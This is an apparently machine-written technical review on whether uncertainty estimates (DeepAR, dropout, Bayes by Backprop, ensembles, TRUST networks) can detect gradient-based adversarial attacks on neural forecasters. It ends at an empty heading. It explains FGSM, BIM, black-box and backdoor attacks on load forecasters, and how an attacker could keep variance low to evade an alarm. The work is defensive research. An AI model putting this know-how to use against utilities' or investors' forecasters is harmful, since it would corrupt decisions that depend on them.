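# Detecting adversarial attacks on time-series forecasters through uncertainty estimates

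## Forecasting models, gradient-based attacks and the case for using uncertainty

Time-series forecasting estimates future values of a quantity from its past values. Grid operators use it to forecast electricity demand, and investors use it to forecast share prices. Neural networks now make many of these forecasts, and they have a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. A small, well-chosen change to the input can make the output much less accurate than the size of the change would suggest. Deliberately making such a change is called an adversarial attack.

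Some forecasters also estimate how uncertain each forecast is. If that estimate rose whenever someone had tampered with the input, operators could use it to detect attacks with little extra computation. There is little evidence on whether forecasters' estimates do rise, and by enough to be useful. Most of it comes from one study of recurrent networks, and much of what else researchers know about the idea comes from work on image classifiers.

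### What a forecaster computes

A forecaster takes a window of past values and predicts one or more future values. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the window covers L time steps and the forecast covers the next H. Each time step may hold several variables, such as a household's power, voltage and current. Sliding the window one step at a time along a series of T time steps yields T − L − H + 1 pairs of inputs and targets, so each reading appears in many overlapping windows. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its forecasts fit the targets closely.

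A plain feed-forward network takes in the whole window at once. A recurrent network takes it one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In its simplest form the update is

sₜ = tanh(U xₜ + W sₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the reading at time t, sₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the step before, and U and W are matrices of weights that stay the same at every step. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last reading, an output layer turns the final hidden state into the forecast.

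Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long windows, because the gradients that guide training shrink or explode as they pass back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases this with a second vector, the cell state cₜ, and with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale what passes through them:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

sₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ denotes element-wise multiplication. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new content gₜ is added, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the result reaches the hidden state. When fₜ is near 1 and iₜ is near 0, the cell state barely changes from one step to the next, so a reading at the start of the window can still affect the forecast. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state. Its update is sₜ = zₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁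 + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ, where the update gate zₜ mixes the old hidden state with a candidate hₜ. A reset gate scales down the old state before it is used to compute the candidate.

Many such networks output a single number for each future step, such as 2.3 kW, so an operator cannot tell from the forecast whether 3.5 kW would be surprising. A probabilistic forecaster instead outputs a predictive distribution, often as a mean and a variance. DeepAR, an LSTM forecaster, has one output for the mean and another for the standard deviation. *TRustworthy Uncertainty Propagation for Sequential Time-Series Analysis in RNNs* (Dera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes TRUST networks, which treat every weight as a random quantity and compute the resulting mean and variance of the forecast. Other models output a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. These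 estimates measure different things, but each is available as soon as the forecast is.

### Two attacks that use the gradient

Training holds the data fixed and changes the parameters to lower a loss. An attack does the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and changing the data to raise the loss. For forecasters the loss is usually the mean squared error over the H forecast steps:

J(x, y) = (1/H) Σₕ (ŷₕ − yₕ)²

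Here ŷ is the forecast and y the true future. The gradient of J with respect to the input tells the attacker how much the loss would change for a small change in each input value, and one backward pass through the network yields it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

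The attack raises each input value by ε where the gradient is positive, lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative, and leaves it unchanged where the gradient is zero. The severity of the attack, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value.

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

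x′₀ = x,  x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip{x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x′ₖ, y))}

Clipping moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The step size, α, is worth checking in any experiment. Dera and colleagues set α to 1 on their forecasting data but allow an ε of at most 0.2, so a single step already reaches the limit and their BIM searches little more finely than FGSM.

We can illustrate FGSM with a forecaster small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it predicts the next hour's load from the last three readings with the formula ŷ = 0.9 × newest − 0.3 × middle + 0.4 × oldest. The readings, from oldest to newest, are 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 kW, so the forecast ŷ is 2.30 kW. The true value y will be 2.20 kW. The gradient of the squared error with respect to each reading is 2(ŷ − y) = 0.2 times that reading's weight. The attacker can change each reading by at most ε = 0.1 kW.

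| Reading | Weight | Clean value (kW) | Gradient | Attacked value (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0.9 | 2.4 | +0.18 | 2.5 |
| Middle | −0.3 | 2.2 | −0.06 | 2.1 |
| Oldest | 0.4 | 2.0 | +0.08 | 2.1 |

The forecast moves by 0.16 kW to 2.46 kW. This change equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 1.6), and it increases the error from 0.10 to 0.26 kW. BIM would give the same result, since the signs of a linear model's gradient stay the same at every step. Its repeated steps help only when the model is nonlinear.

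Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Random changes of the same size partly cancel, and with equal weights and random signs the typical shift is only εm√n. The attack's shift is therefore larger by a factor of √n, which is small for three inputs but about ten for a forecaster that takes 14 time steps of seven variables, or 98 inputs. This assumes the model is linear, and real networks are not quite linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which counts against the explanation, though FGSM still works.

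In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) applied both image attacks to forecasters. They trained an LSTM, a GRU and a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the series, on household power consumption and on Google's share price. At ε = 0.2, FGSM raised the root mean square error (RMSE) on the power data by 11% to 20%, and BIM raised it by 22% to 26%. On the share price, BIM raised it by 27% to 35%. The attacks also transferred between models. BIM inputs built for the CNN raised the GRU's error on the share price by 23.4%, compared with 28.9% for inputs built for the GRU. Mode and Hoque knew of no earlier attack on deep regression models for multivariate series, but Yize Chen and colleagues had attacked load forecasters using the sign of the gradient the year before.

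### Reading ε and decibels

The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the data. Dera and colleagues keep attacked inputs between 0 and 1 and use severities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on both of their forecasting datasets. The largest is an obvious change because it shifts readings by a fifth of the full range.

Studies also give the strength of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

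SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of clean signal / power of perturbation)

Power here is the average of the squared values, so the perturbation's typical size is 10^(−SNR/20) times the signal's. A lower SNR therefore means a stronger perturbation. The perturbation is about 1.6% of the signal's size at 36 dB, 20% at 14 dB and 40% at 8 dB, and the two are equal at 0 dB. FGSM moves nearly every value by exactly ε, so the typical size of its perturbation is about ε. For a signal with a typical size of 0.5, severities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to SNRs of about 20, 14 and 8 dB.

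The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can make an attack look smaller than it is when the series has a high average level, because that level counts towards the signal's power unless it is subtracted first. The hand-worked attack above has an SNR of about 27 dB, which sounds faint, but it changes each reading by 0.1 kW in a series that moves by only 0.2 kW from hour to hour.

### Who can alter the input

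Forecasting models depend on outside data, and an attacker could tamper with any of its sources. Mode and Hoque point to sensors on engines, pipelines and power grids, and to financial data. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) targeted the weather forecasts that utilities download from online services. These are easier to attack because a utility may guard its model well but still have no control over the temperature data it receives.

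These attacks happen at test time, after the model has been trained. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants altered series in the training set. The trained model then forecasts well on clean inputs and goes wrong only when a particular trigger pattern appears. Uncertainty is a less natural defence against backdoor attacks because the trigger is part of the training data and may not be unfamiliar to the model.

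Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture, parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, as *ReLATE+* (2025) defines it, the attacker sees only outputs. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of energy forecasting, treats black-box attacks as the most realistic kind. Chen and colleagues tried two of them on an LSTM load forecaster. In one, the attacker trains a substitute model on historical data and attacks that. In the other, the attacker queries the real model with each input nudged up and then down, and estimates the gradient from the difference in outputs. With temperature changes of at most 4°F, the forecaster's mean percentage error rose from 1.51% to 9.04% under the substitute attack and to 11.87% under the query attack. The substitute had the same training data as its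 target, which favors the attacker, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using other data could weaken the attack.

Experiments often give the attacker information that a real attacker would not have. The FGSM formula needs the true future y, which *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* reasonably assumes the attacker does not know. If the attacker replaces y with the model's own forecast, the squared error and its gradient are both zero, so FGSM changes nothing. The attacker must instead push the forecast up or down, as Chen and colleagues do, or toward a chosen value. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, distinguish targeted attacks, which steer the output toward a particular result, from untargeted ones, which only make it wrong.

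Attacks on forecasters also face a constraint that image attacks do not, because a reading stays in the record and must have the same value in every window that contains it. FGSM treats each window separately. In the example above, it raises the newest reading to 2.5 kW. An hour later, that reading is in the middle slot, where the weight is negative, and if the forecast is again too high, FGSM would lower the reading to 2.3 kW. The meter log can hold only one of these values. Su and colleagues require a single change per timestamp across all windows, and note that earlier attacks on forecasters overlook this constraint. Results for window-by-window attacks may therefore overstate what a real intruder could achieve. Passing the altered data through a physical sensor might also weaken an attack, though Kurakin and colleagues found that many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after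 being printed and photographed.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026), which studies attacks on live streams, provides a reasonable threat model for detection. The attacker has white-box access at test time, keeps each change small and chooses when to attack, but cannot alter the model's parameters, the training data or the anomaly detector.

### The detection argument

An operator who waits to see which forecasts turn out wrong can usually catch an attack only after acting on the forecast. A utility that schedules its generators a day ahead, for example, learns of the error a day too late. An uncertainty estimate is available at the same time as the forecast, and Dera and colleagues suggest that it can serve as a warning. The case for using it as an alarm needs four premises.

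- **P1:** An attacked input differs from the training data in a way the model can register.
- **P2:** The uncertainty estimate rises with that difference.
- **P3:** The rise stands out from ordinary variation in uncertainty.
- **P4:** The attacker does not, or cannot, hold the rise down.

A threshold on the uncertainty will catch attacks if all four conditions hold. If any of them fails, the detector will miss some attacks or raise so many false alarms that people ignore it.

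In favour of P1, Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial images as points in regions where real data seldom fall. This is less obvious for forecasting windows. In the example, the clean window climbs steadily (2.0, 2.2, 2.4) and the attacked one is flat and then jumps (2.1, 2.1, 2.5), but households produce windows like the attacked one every day. *Fre-CW* (2025) describes a trade-off for the attacker, in which very small perturbations may cause no substantial error and large ones are easier to detect. P1 is therefore most likely to hold for attacks that need a large ε to do harm.

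P2 is a claim about the uncertainty estimate, and the arithmetic does not guarantee it. Suppose the weights of the three-reading forecaster are uncertain, independently and equally. The part of the predictive variance that comes from the weights is then proportional to the sum of the squared readings. The attack raises that sum from 14.60 to 15.07, or about 3%, while the squared error grows nearly sevenfold. An attack in the opposite direction, which pulls the forecast down to 2.14 kW, lowers the variance by about 3%. The forecast depends on the direction of the change, whereas this variance depends mostly on the size of the readings. A deep network with non-linear layers may behave better or worse, so P2 has to be tested by measurement. Results from image classifiers suggest caution. One network attacked by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images with an average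 confidence of 97.6%, although that confidence was the classifier's ordinary output probability and did not account for uncertainty about the weights.

P3 is complicated by the fact that attacks are not the only source of forecast uncertainty. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues observe that prediction intervals can widen in volatile periods and narrow in stable ones, even without an attack. Their attack is triggered when the current interval is among the widest of the recent past. (They describe wide intervals as a sign of confidence, which reverses the usual reading and contradicts their stated aim of attacking when the model is confident.) Whatever the intention, this rule places the attacks in periods when high uncertainty looks normal.

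Random noise, natural anomalies and drift can all look like attacks to a detector that relies only on uncertainty. Random noise, from a cheap sensor or a poor connection, does not depend on the model's weights and does much less harm than an attack of equal strength. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found this when comparing attacks with Gaussian noise on TimeGPT and LLMTime, two forecasters built on large pretrained models. Dera and colleagues nonetheless saw the predictive variance of their networks rise under both Gaussian noise and attack. A natural anomaly is a real event, such as a surge in heating on a freezing night. The readings are correct, but the model was trained on few like them. Drift is a lasting change in how the series behaves, as when a household buys an electric car, and it can keep uncertainty high for months until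 someone retrains the model.

An alarm based only on uncertainty therefore shows, at best, that an input is unusual. Operators may want to know that in every case, but the right response depends on the cause. They would replace the noisy sensor, retrain after drift, leave the cold-night readings alone, and cut off a compromised data feed. Evidence other than the forecaster's uncertainty can help identify the cause. Timing helps a little, since drift persists and a selective attack is intermittent. A second source for the same reading might also help, because it would confirm a real cold snap and contradict a forged one.

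P4 depends on the attacker's aims and knowledge, so no property of the forecaster can fully guarantee it. With the squared-error loss given above, FGSM and BIM are designed to increase forecast error and do nothing to limit the variance. But an attacker with white-box access to a probabilistic forecaster can compute the gradient of its variance as easily as the gradient of its forecast, and can add a term to the loss that keeps the variance low. Experiments with plain FGSM and BIM can therefore support P1, P2 and P3, but they cannot test P4 because they assume it holds.

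## What each uncertainty estimate measures

Premise P2 of the detection argument is that a forecaster's uncertainty rises as an attacked input moves away from the training data. Whether it does depends on how the forecaster computes uncertainty. Some forecasters have an extra network output that estimates the likely size of the error. Others compare the forecasts that different plausible weights would give. Neither calculation directly measures how unusual the input is, so any rise in uncertainty on an attacked input is indirect.

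### Splitting the variance

A forecast can be uncertain because the future is partly random or because the model's weights may be wrong. Randomness in the data, such as whether someone will switch on an oven in the next hour, is aleatoric uncertainty, and it would remain with unlimited training data. Uncertainty about the weights is epistemic, and more data would reduce it. The law of total variance separates the two:

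Var(y | x) = Var[E(y | W, x)] + E[Var(y | W, x)]

Each plausible set of network weights gives its own mean forecast, and the variance of those means is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the noise variance, averaged over the sets of weights. For a network f with constant noise variance σ², Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, write the sum of the two parts as Var(f_W(x)) + σ², where W stands for the weights, treated as random.

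Adding the noise term makes an alarm less sensitive. Suppose each weight of the three-reading forecaster has a variance of 0.001 and the noise variance is 0.04. On the clean window, the epistemic part is 0.0146 and the total is 0.0546. The attack raises the epistemic part by 3%, as before, but it raises the total by less than 1%, to 0.0551.

The law also assumes that the future follows from the window the model receives. An attack breaks this assumption because the forecaster receives an altered window x′, while the real future still follows from the original window x. Even a perfect predictive variance at x′ would describe only how much the future varies after genuine windows that look like x′. If an attacker makes a volatile evening look like a quiet night, a low variance is correct for the window the model received. Zhu and Laptev use the term model misspecification for the general problem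 of test data coming from a different population than the training data. They count it as a third source of uncertainty and note its resemblance to adversarial examples in computer vision.

### Spreads that the network learns to output

DeepAR takes the most direct route. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, compute the mean and standard deviation of the next value from the same hidden state s:

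μ = w_μᵀ s + b_μ

σ = log(1 + exp(w_σᵀ s + b_σ))

The second formula, called softplus, keeps σ positive. Training adjusts all the parameters to maximize the likelihood of the observed values. For a Gaussian distribution this means minimizing

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

for each value, apart from a constant. If we hold the error fixed, the expression is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. Over many training windows with similar hidden states, σ² therefore settles near their mean squared error. DeepAR's σ is a learned summary of how far off the forecasts were after similar windows. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty and uses a single set of weights, so it has no epistemic part.

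This training does not force σ to rise on unfamiliar inputs. If an attack changes the hidden state by Δs, the forecast moves by w_μᵀΔs and the input to the softplus moves by w_σᵀΔs. An attack on the squared error moves the forecast a lot, but σ can rise, fall or stay the same. It rises if the altered window happens to resemble volatile periods in the training data. σ also has an upper limit, because every entry of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1. However strange the input is, w_σᵀs cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of the weights in w_σ.

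The effect on σ also depends on the attacker's loss. If the attacker uses the likelihood loss above instead of the squared error, the gradient pushes σ down when the error is larger than σ, because a large error with a narrow spread gives a higher loss, and pushes it up when the error is smaller. Dera and colleagues build their attacks using a loss with the same two terms, so the attacks themselves may push the variance in either direction.

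An attack can also change σ through the way DeepAR handles scale. DeepAR trains one model on many series of very different scales, such as the sales of half a million products. It divides each series by a scale factor, ν = 1 + the average of the window, and multiplies the scale-dependent outputs, including σ, by the same factor. If we apply this to the three-reading window, the FGSM attack raises ν from 3.20 to about 3.23, which widens σ by 1% even if the rest of the network's output does not change. Raising all three readings by 0.1 kW would widen σ by 3%, and lowering them all by the same amount would narrow it by 3%. This change in σ depends on the level of the series and has little to do with how damaging the attack is.

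To forecast several steps ahead, DeepAR draws a random value from its predicted distribution for the next step, feeds it back as if it were a real reading, and repeats until the end of the horizon. Each run produces one possible path, and the spread of many paths gives the uncertainty at each step. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) explain that sampling is necessary because each hidden state depends on the value just drawn, so the distribution of later values generally has no exact formula.

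An attack does not necessarily change the spread of the paths either. Suppose the forecast for each step is *a* times the previous value and σ is constant. The variance is then σ² one step ahead and σ²(1 + a²) two steps ahead, and neither depends on the readings. In a non-linear network, the spread can grow if the attack moves the hidden state to a region where small differences between sampled values have large effects. But the spread still leaves out epistemic uncertainty because every path uses the same weights, and drawing more paths only makes the estimate more precise.

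Conformalized quantile regression produces a prediction interval instead of a variance. It starts with two trained functions, q_lo and q_hi, which estimate a low and a high quantile of the future value. For a 90% interval these are the 5% and 95% quantiles. It then corrects them with a calibration set of m windows that were not part of the training data. Each calibration window gets a score:

Eᵢ = max{q_lo(xᵢ) − yᵢ, yᵢ − q_hi(xᵢ)}

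The score is positive if the true value fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. The correction Q is the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where α is the share of misses the operator accepts. With 99 calibration windows and α = 0.1, Q is the 90th smallest. The final interval runs from q_lo(x) − Q to q_hi(x) + Q, so its width is

q_hi(x) − q_lo(x) + 2Q

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use the width of the prediction interval as the uncertainty measure for a convolutional network that forecasts household power use. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) proves that intervals calibrated by its method miss the true value no more often than the chosen error rate. The proof requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, and attacked windows generally violate this condition.

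The correction does not help with detection because Q is the same for every input. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) notes that Q can be negative, which tightens intervals that were too wide, and that ordinary conformal regression gives intervals of fixed size, so their width could never reveal an attack. Any change in width under attack must therefore come from the two quantile functions, which have the same weakness as DeepAR's σ. They fit the spread of the training data, and an attack that raises both by 0.16 kW leaves the width unchanged.

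The quantile functions can cross, so that the low estimate exceeds the high one. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) shows that crossing is unlikely for linear quantile models with enough training data and a bounded set of inputs. Neural networks on attacked windows have no such guarantee, and a narrow or negative interval width there could indicate a failure that an alarm triggered only by wide intervals would miss.

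### Comparing forecasts from different weights

The remaining methods vary the weights and measure how much the forecast changes. They differ in where the alternative weights come from.

Dropout switches off random units during training to limit overfitting, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so at forecasting time. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) adapted it to recurrent networks. Earlier methods chose new units to switch off at every time step and did not apply dropout to the recurrent connections, since many researchers believed that noise there would build up over long sequences. Gal and Ghahramani draw one random mask of units to switch off per pass and use it for the whole window, including on the recurrent connections. Each pass is therefore a forecast from a slightly different network. In Bayesian terms, the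 masks approximate the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the training data. Under this approximation, each row of a weight matrix is close to zero with probability p and close to its trained value otherwise.

Zhu and Laptev turn this into an uncertainty estimate as follows:

1. Run the window through the network B times, with a new mask each time.
2. Use the average of the B outputs as the forecast.
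3. Compute the variance of the outputs, η₁², as the uncertainty about the model.
4. Add η₂², the mean squared error on a separate validation set, as the noise.

The noise term is constant, so only η₁² can change in response to an attack. Zhu and Laptev also apply dropout to the LSTM encoder, the part of their network that condenses the window into a short vector. They train the encoder separately first, so that unusual inputs will show up in that vector and affect η₁².

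For a linear forecaster that drops each reading with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) Σ(wᵢxᵢ)². On the three-reading example, the attack that pushes the forecast up raises this variance by about 7%, and the opposite attack lowers it by about as much. The change is larger than the 3% from equally uncertain weights because the newest reading has the largest weight and so dominates the sum. More generally, dropout variance grows when the forecast comes to depend heavily on a few inputs or units, which an attack may or may not cause.

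Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions*, criticize dropout-based uncertainty as often hard to calibrate and generally ill-posed, because the approximate posterior does not narrow as the training set grows. The linear formula above has this problem because it contains p and the trained weights but not the number of training windows. Ten times as much data would leave the spread roughly the same, so "epistemic" only loosely describes what dropout measures. This matters less for an alarm, which only needs attacked windows to score higher than clean ones.

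The number of passes matters more. Dera and colleagues use 20 passes per window. If the outputs are roughly normal, a variance estimated from 20 passes has a standard error of about 32%, so a 7% rise on a single window would be indistinguishable from sampling noise. Zhu and Laptev found that a few hundred passes usually give a stable estimate, and 300 would cut the standard error to about 8%. Averaging over many windows also reveals small rises, but an operator who wants an alarm for each forecast cannot do this.

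Bayes by Backprop learns the distribution of the weights instead of deriving it from dropout. Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, give every weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ of its own. For each batch of training data they draw random numbers ε from a standard normal distribution, set the weights to θ = μ + σε, run the network as usual, and use the gradients to update μ and σ. The loss is

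−E[log p(y | θ, x)] + KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)]

The expectation rewards weights that fit the data. The KL term measures how far the learned distribution q is from a prior p chosen before training. Weights that the data barely constrain stay close to the prior and keep a large σ. Each draw of the weights stays fixed throughout a sequence, as with dropout masks. At forecasting time, the network runs repeatedly with newly drawn weights, and the variance of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate.

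For small σ, this variance is approximately

Var(f) ≈ Σⱼ σⱼ² (∂f/∂θⱼ)²

The forecast variance due to uncertainty about the weights rises when an altered input makes the forecast more sensitive to poorly constrained weights. For example, if a rainfall input was nearly always zero in training, the data barely constrain its weight, so an attacker who alters that input will increase the variance. But an attack follows the gradient with respect to the inputs, while the variance depends on gradients with respect to the weights. An attacker can therefore distort the forecast through weights that the data constrain well and leave the variance almost unchanged.

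Treating the weights as independent can hide a rise in epistemic variance that an exact calculation would show. For example, suppose a forecaster with two inputs, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is trained on pairs of consecutive readings that are almost always equal. The data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ well but barely constrain the difference w₁ − w₂. If the sum has a variance of 0.01, the difference has a variance of 0.6, and the two are uncorrelated, the epistemic variance for the window (1, 1) is 0.01. An attack that changes the window to (1.2, 0.8) raises it to 0.034, because the forecast now depends on the difference. Bayes by Backprop has to approximate the joint distribution of the weights with independent distributions. The approximation that minimizes its loss gives each weight a variance of about 0.0098, so the same attack raises the epistemic variance only from 0.0197 to 0.0205.

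The exact variance therefore more than triples, while the approximate one rises by 4%. Neighboring readings in a time series are usually similar, and gradient attacks can break that similarity by raising one reading and lowering the next, as FGSM did in the hand-worked example. A good epistemic estimate should detect this kind of change. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type typically underestimate the uncertainty of the weights.

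Deep ensembles avoid the problem of approximating a posterior by training several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, as DeepAR does, and trains on the full dataset from a different random starting point. (Giving each network a random resample of the data made the results worse, perhaps because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.) The ensemble's forecast μ* is the average of the means, and its variance is

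σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

where M is the number of networks. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between the means is the epistemic part.

Suppose five networks forecast 2.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4 kW, each with a variance of 0.04. The variance among the forecasts adds 0.004, for a total of 0.044. If an attack raises all five forecasts by 0.16 kW, the total stays at 0.044. If it spreads them out to 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.7 kW, the total rises to 0.08. An ensemble therefore helps detect attacks that affect its members differently. Mode and Hoque's results are discouraging because attacks built for their convolutional network harmed their GRU nearly as much as attacks built for the GRU itself. Networks with the same architecture and training data probably share even more weaknesses.

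Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted networks to 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and found that combining them into an ensemble improved the uncertainty estimates, especially far from the data. But a small gradient attack may not move a window far from the training data. They also caution that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to handle a change in the kind of data the model receives.

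*Comparison of Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Learning in Time Series Regression* (Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) provides some evidence on how these methods compare on clean series. It uses small networks to forecast air pollution in Beijing and air pressure from the previous 12 hours of data. It scores the forecasts by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes both errors and variances that are too large or too small, so lower is better. On the pollution data, an LSTM ensemble scored 1.61, an LSTM with only a learned variance 8.04, dropout 8.59 and Bayes by Backprop 102.71. The ranking on air pressure was the same. The Bayes by Backprop result is a poor guide to Fortunato and colleagues' method, however, because the LSTM layers had ordinary fixed weights and the model's forecasts were worse than predicting the average.

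Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro's less formal checks matter more for P2. The researchers expected uncertainty to rise with the size of the error and with how far ahead the model forecasts, but no model met every expectation on every measure. If uncertainty does not reliably rise with error on clean data, there is little reason to assume it will on attacked data.

### Moment propagation

TRUST networks also have random weights, but they calculate the variance of the forecast without sampling. Dera and colleagues propagate a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ through every operation in the network, so a single pass gives both the forecast and its variance, with no sampling noise.

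Each unit first multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. In a recurrent network these inputs are the current reading and the previous hidden state, which we can join into one vector x. If the weights w and the vector x are independent, the sum b = wᵀx has mean μ_wᵀμ_x and variance

Var(b) = μ_xᵀ Σ_w μ_x + μ_wᵀ Σ_x μ_w + tr(Σ_w Σ_x)

The term μ_xᵀΣ_wμ_x comes from uncertain weights acting on the average input, and it grows with the size of the readings. The term μ_wᵀΣ_xμ_w passes on the uncertainty already in the hidden state. The trace term, the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ_wΣ_x, is the combined effect of uncertainty in the weights and the state.

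The result then goes through an activation function ψ, such as tanh. A non-linear function distorts a distribution in complicated ways, so Dera and colleagues replace it with a straight line that touches the curve at the mean. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and for a single unit it gives

mean ≈ ψ(μ_b)

variance ≈ Var(b) · ψ′(μ_b)²

The variance shrinks where the curve is flat and survives where it is steep.

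LSTM and GRU cells also multiply their gates with their states. For two uncorrelated quantities *a* and *c*, the variance of the product is

Var(a)Var(c) + μ_a² Var(c) + μ_c² Var(a)

If an LSTM's forget gate is close to 1, this rule carries most of the cell state's variance to the next time step. An altered reading early in the window can therefore still affect the variance at the end.

Dera and colleagues put the final propagated variance where a Gaussian likelihood normally has the noise variance, so training fits it to the squared forecast errors, as in DeepAR. The variance therefore has to cover randomness in the data, even though it comes from the weights. It would not shrink to zero with unlimited data, so we cannot read it as purely epistemic.

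The method also treats the weights as independent of the hidden state at each step, although the same weights helped produce that state. For example, we can multiply a value of 1 twice by a weight with mean 1 and variance 0.01. The result has a variance of 0.040 if both steps use the same random weight, but only 0.020 if we treat the two uses as independent. Sampling methods that keep each draw fixed throughout the sequence avoid this error.

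### When the variance rises and then collapses

A single tanh unit is enough to show that a Bayesian variance can fall as the input moves away. Let the unit compute tanh(wx), where x is a known input and w has mean 1 and variance 0.01. The sum before the activation has mean x and variance 0.01·x². The slope of tanh at x is 1 − tanh²x, so the variance of the output is

0.01 · x² · (1 − tanh²x)²

As x grows, the factor x² raises the variance while the shrinking squared slope lowers it. The variance peaks at about x = 0.77, beyond which the fall in the squared slope outweighs the rise in x².

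| Input x | Slope of tanh | Variance of the unit | Variance after an uncertain output weight | Dropout variance of the unit (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.0020 | 0.0064 | 0.040 |
| 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.0002 | 0.0095 | 0.084 |

An attack that moves x from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the unit's variance by about 30%, but one that moves x from 0.8 to 2 would cut the variance by 90%. P2 is therefore not guaranteed even for a Bayesian estimate. The straight-line approximation does not cause this drop, since calculating the variance of tanh(wx) at x = 2 without it, for a normally distributed weight, gives about 0.00025 instead of 0.0002. Bayes by Backprop would show the same drop, because at x = 2 almost any plausible weight gives an output close to 1.

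The variance depends on the activation function. With the same weight, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged, would have a variance of 0.01·x² for every positive x, which keeps growing with x. Under dropout, a tanh unit that loses its only input with probability 0.1 outputs either 0 or tanh x, and its variance of 0.09·tanh²x levels off instead of falling. If the unit has many inputs, though, the sum can stay large after one is dropped. The tanh output then barely changes, so the dropout variance can be small too.

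Among other simplifications of a real forecaster, the example treats the input as known exactly, so no variance carries over from earlier steps. In a recurrent network, the previous hidden state would add its own variance, which the flat part of the tanh would also shrink.

The example also has only one layer. The fourth column of the table gives the total variance when the unit's output is multiplied by another weight with mean 1 and variance 0.01. The total then rises with x and levels off near 0.01, because the output weight multiplies a value close to 1 and adds its own uncertainty. If the output weight's variance were 0.0001, the total would fall from about 0.0020 at x = 0.8 to 0.0003 at x = 2. Whether the predictive variance collapses therefore depends on which layers have uncertain weights.

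Finally, the unit lacks an LSTM's gates. A forget gate close to 1 preserves variance from earlier in the window, while an output gate close to 0 keeps most of it from reaching the hidden state. An attack changes the gate values too, so it can raise or lower an LSTM's variance without pushing any tanh unit into its flat region.

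## How uncertainty changes as attacks grow stronger

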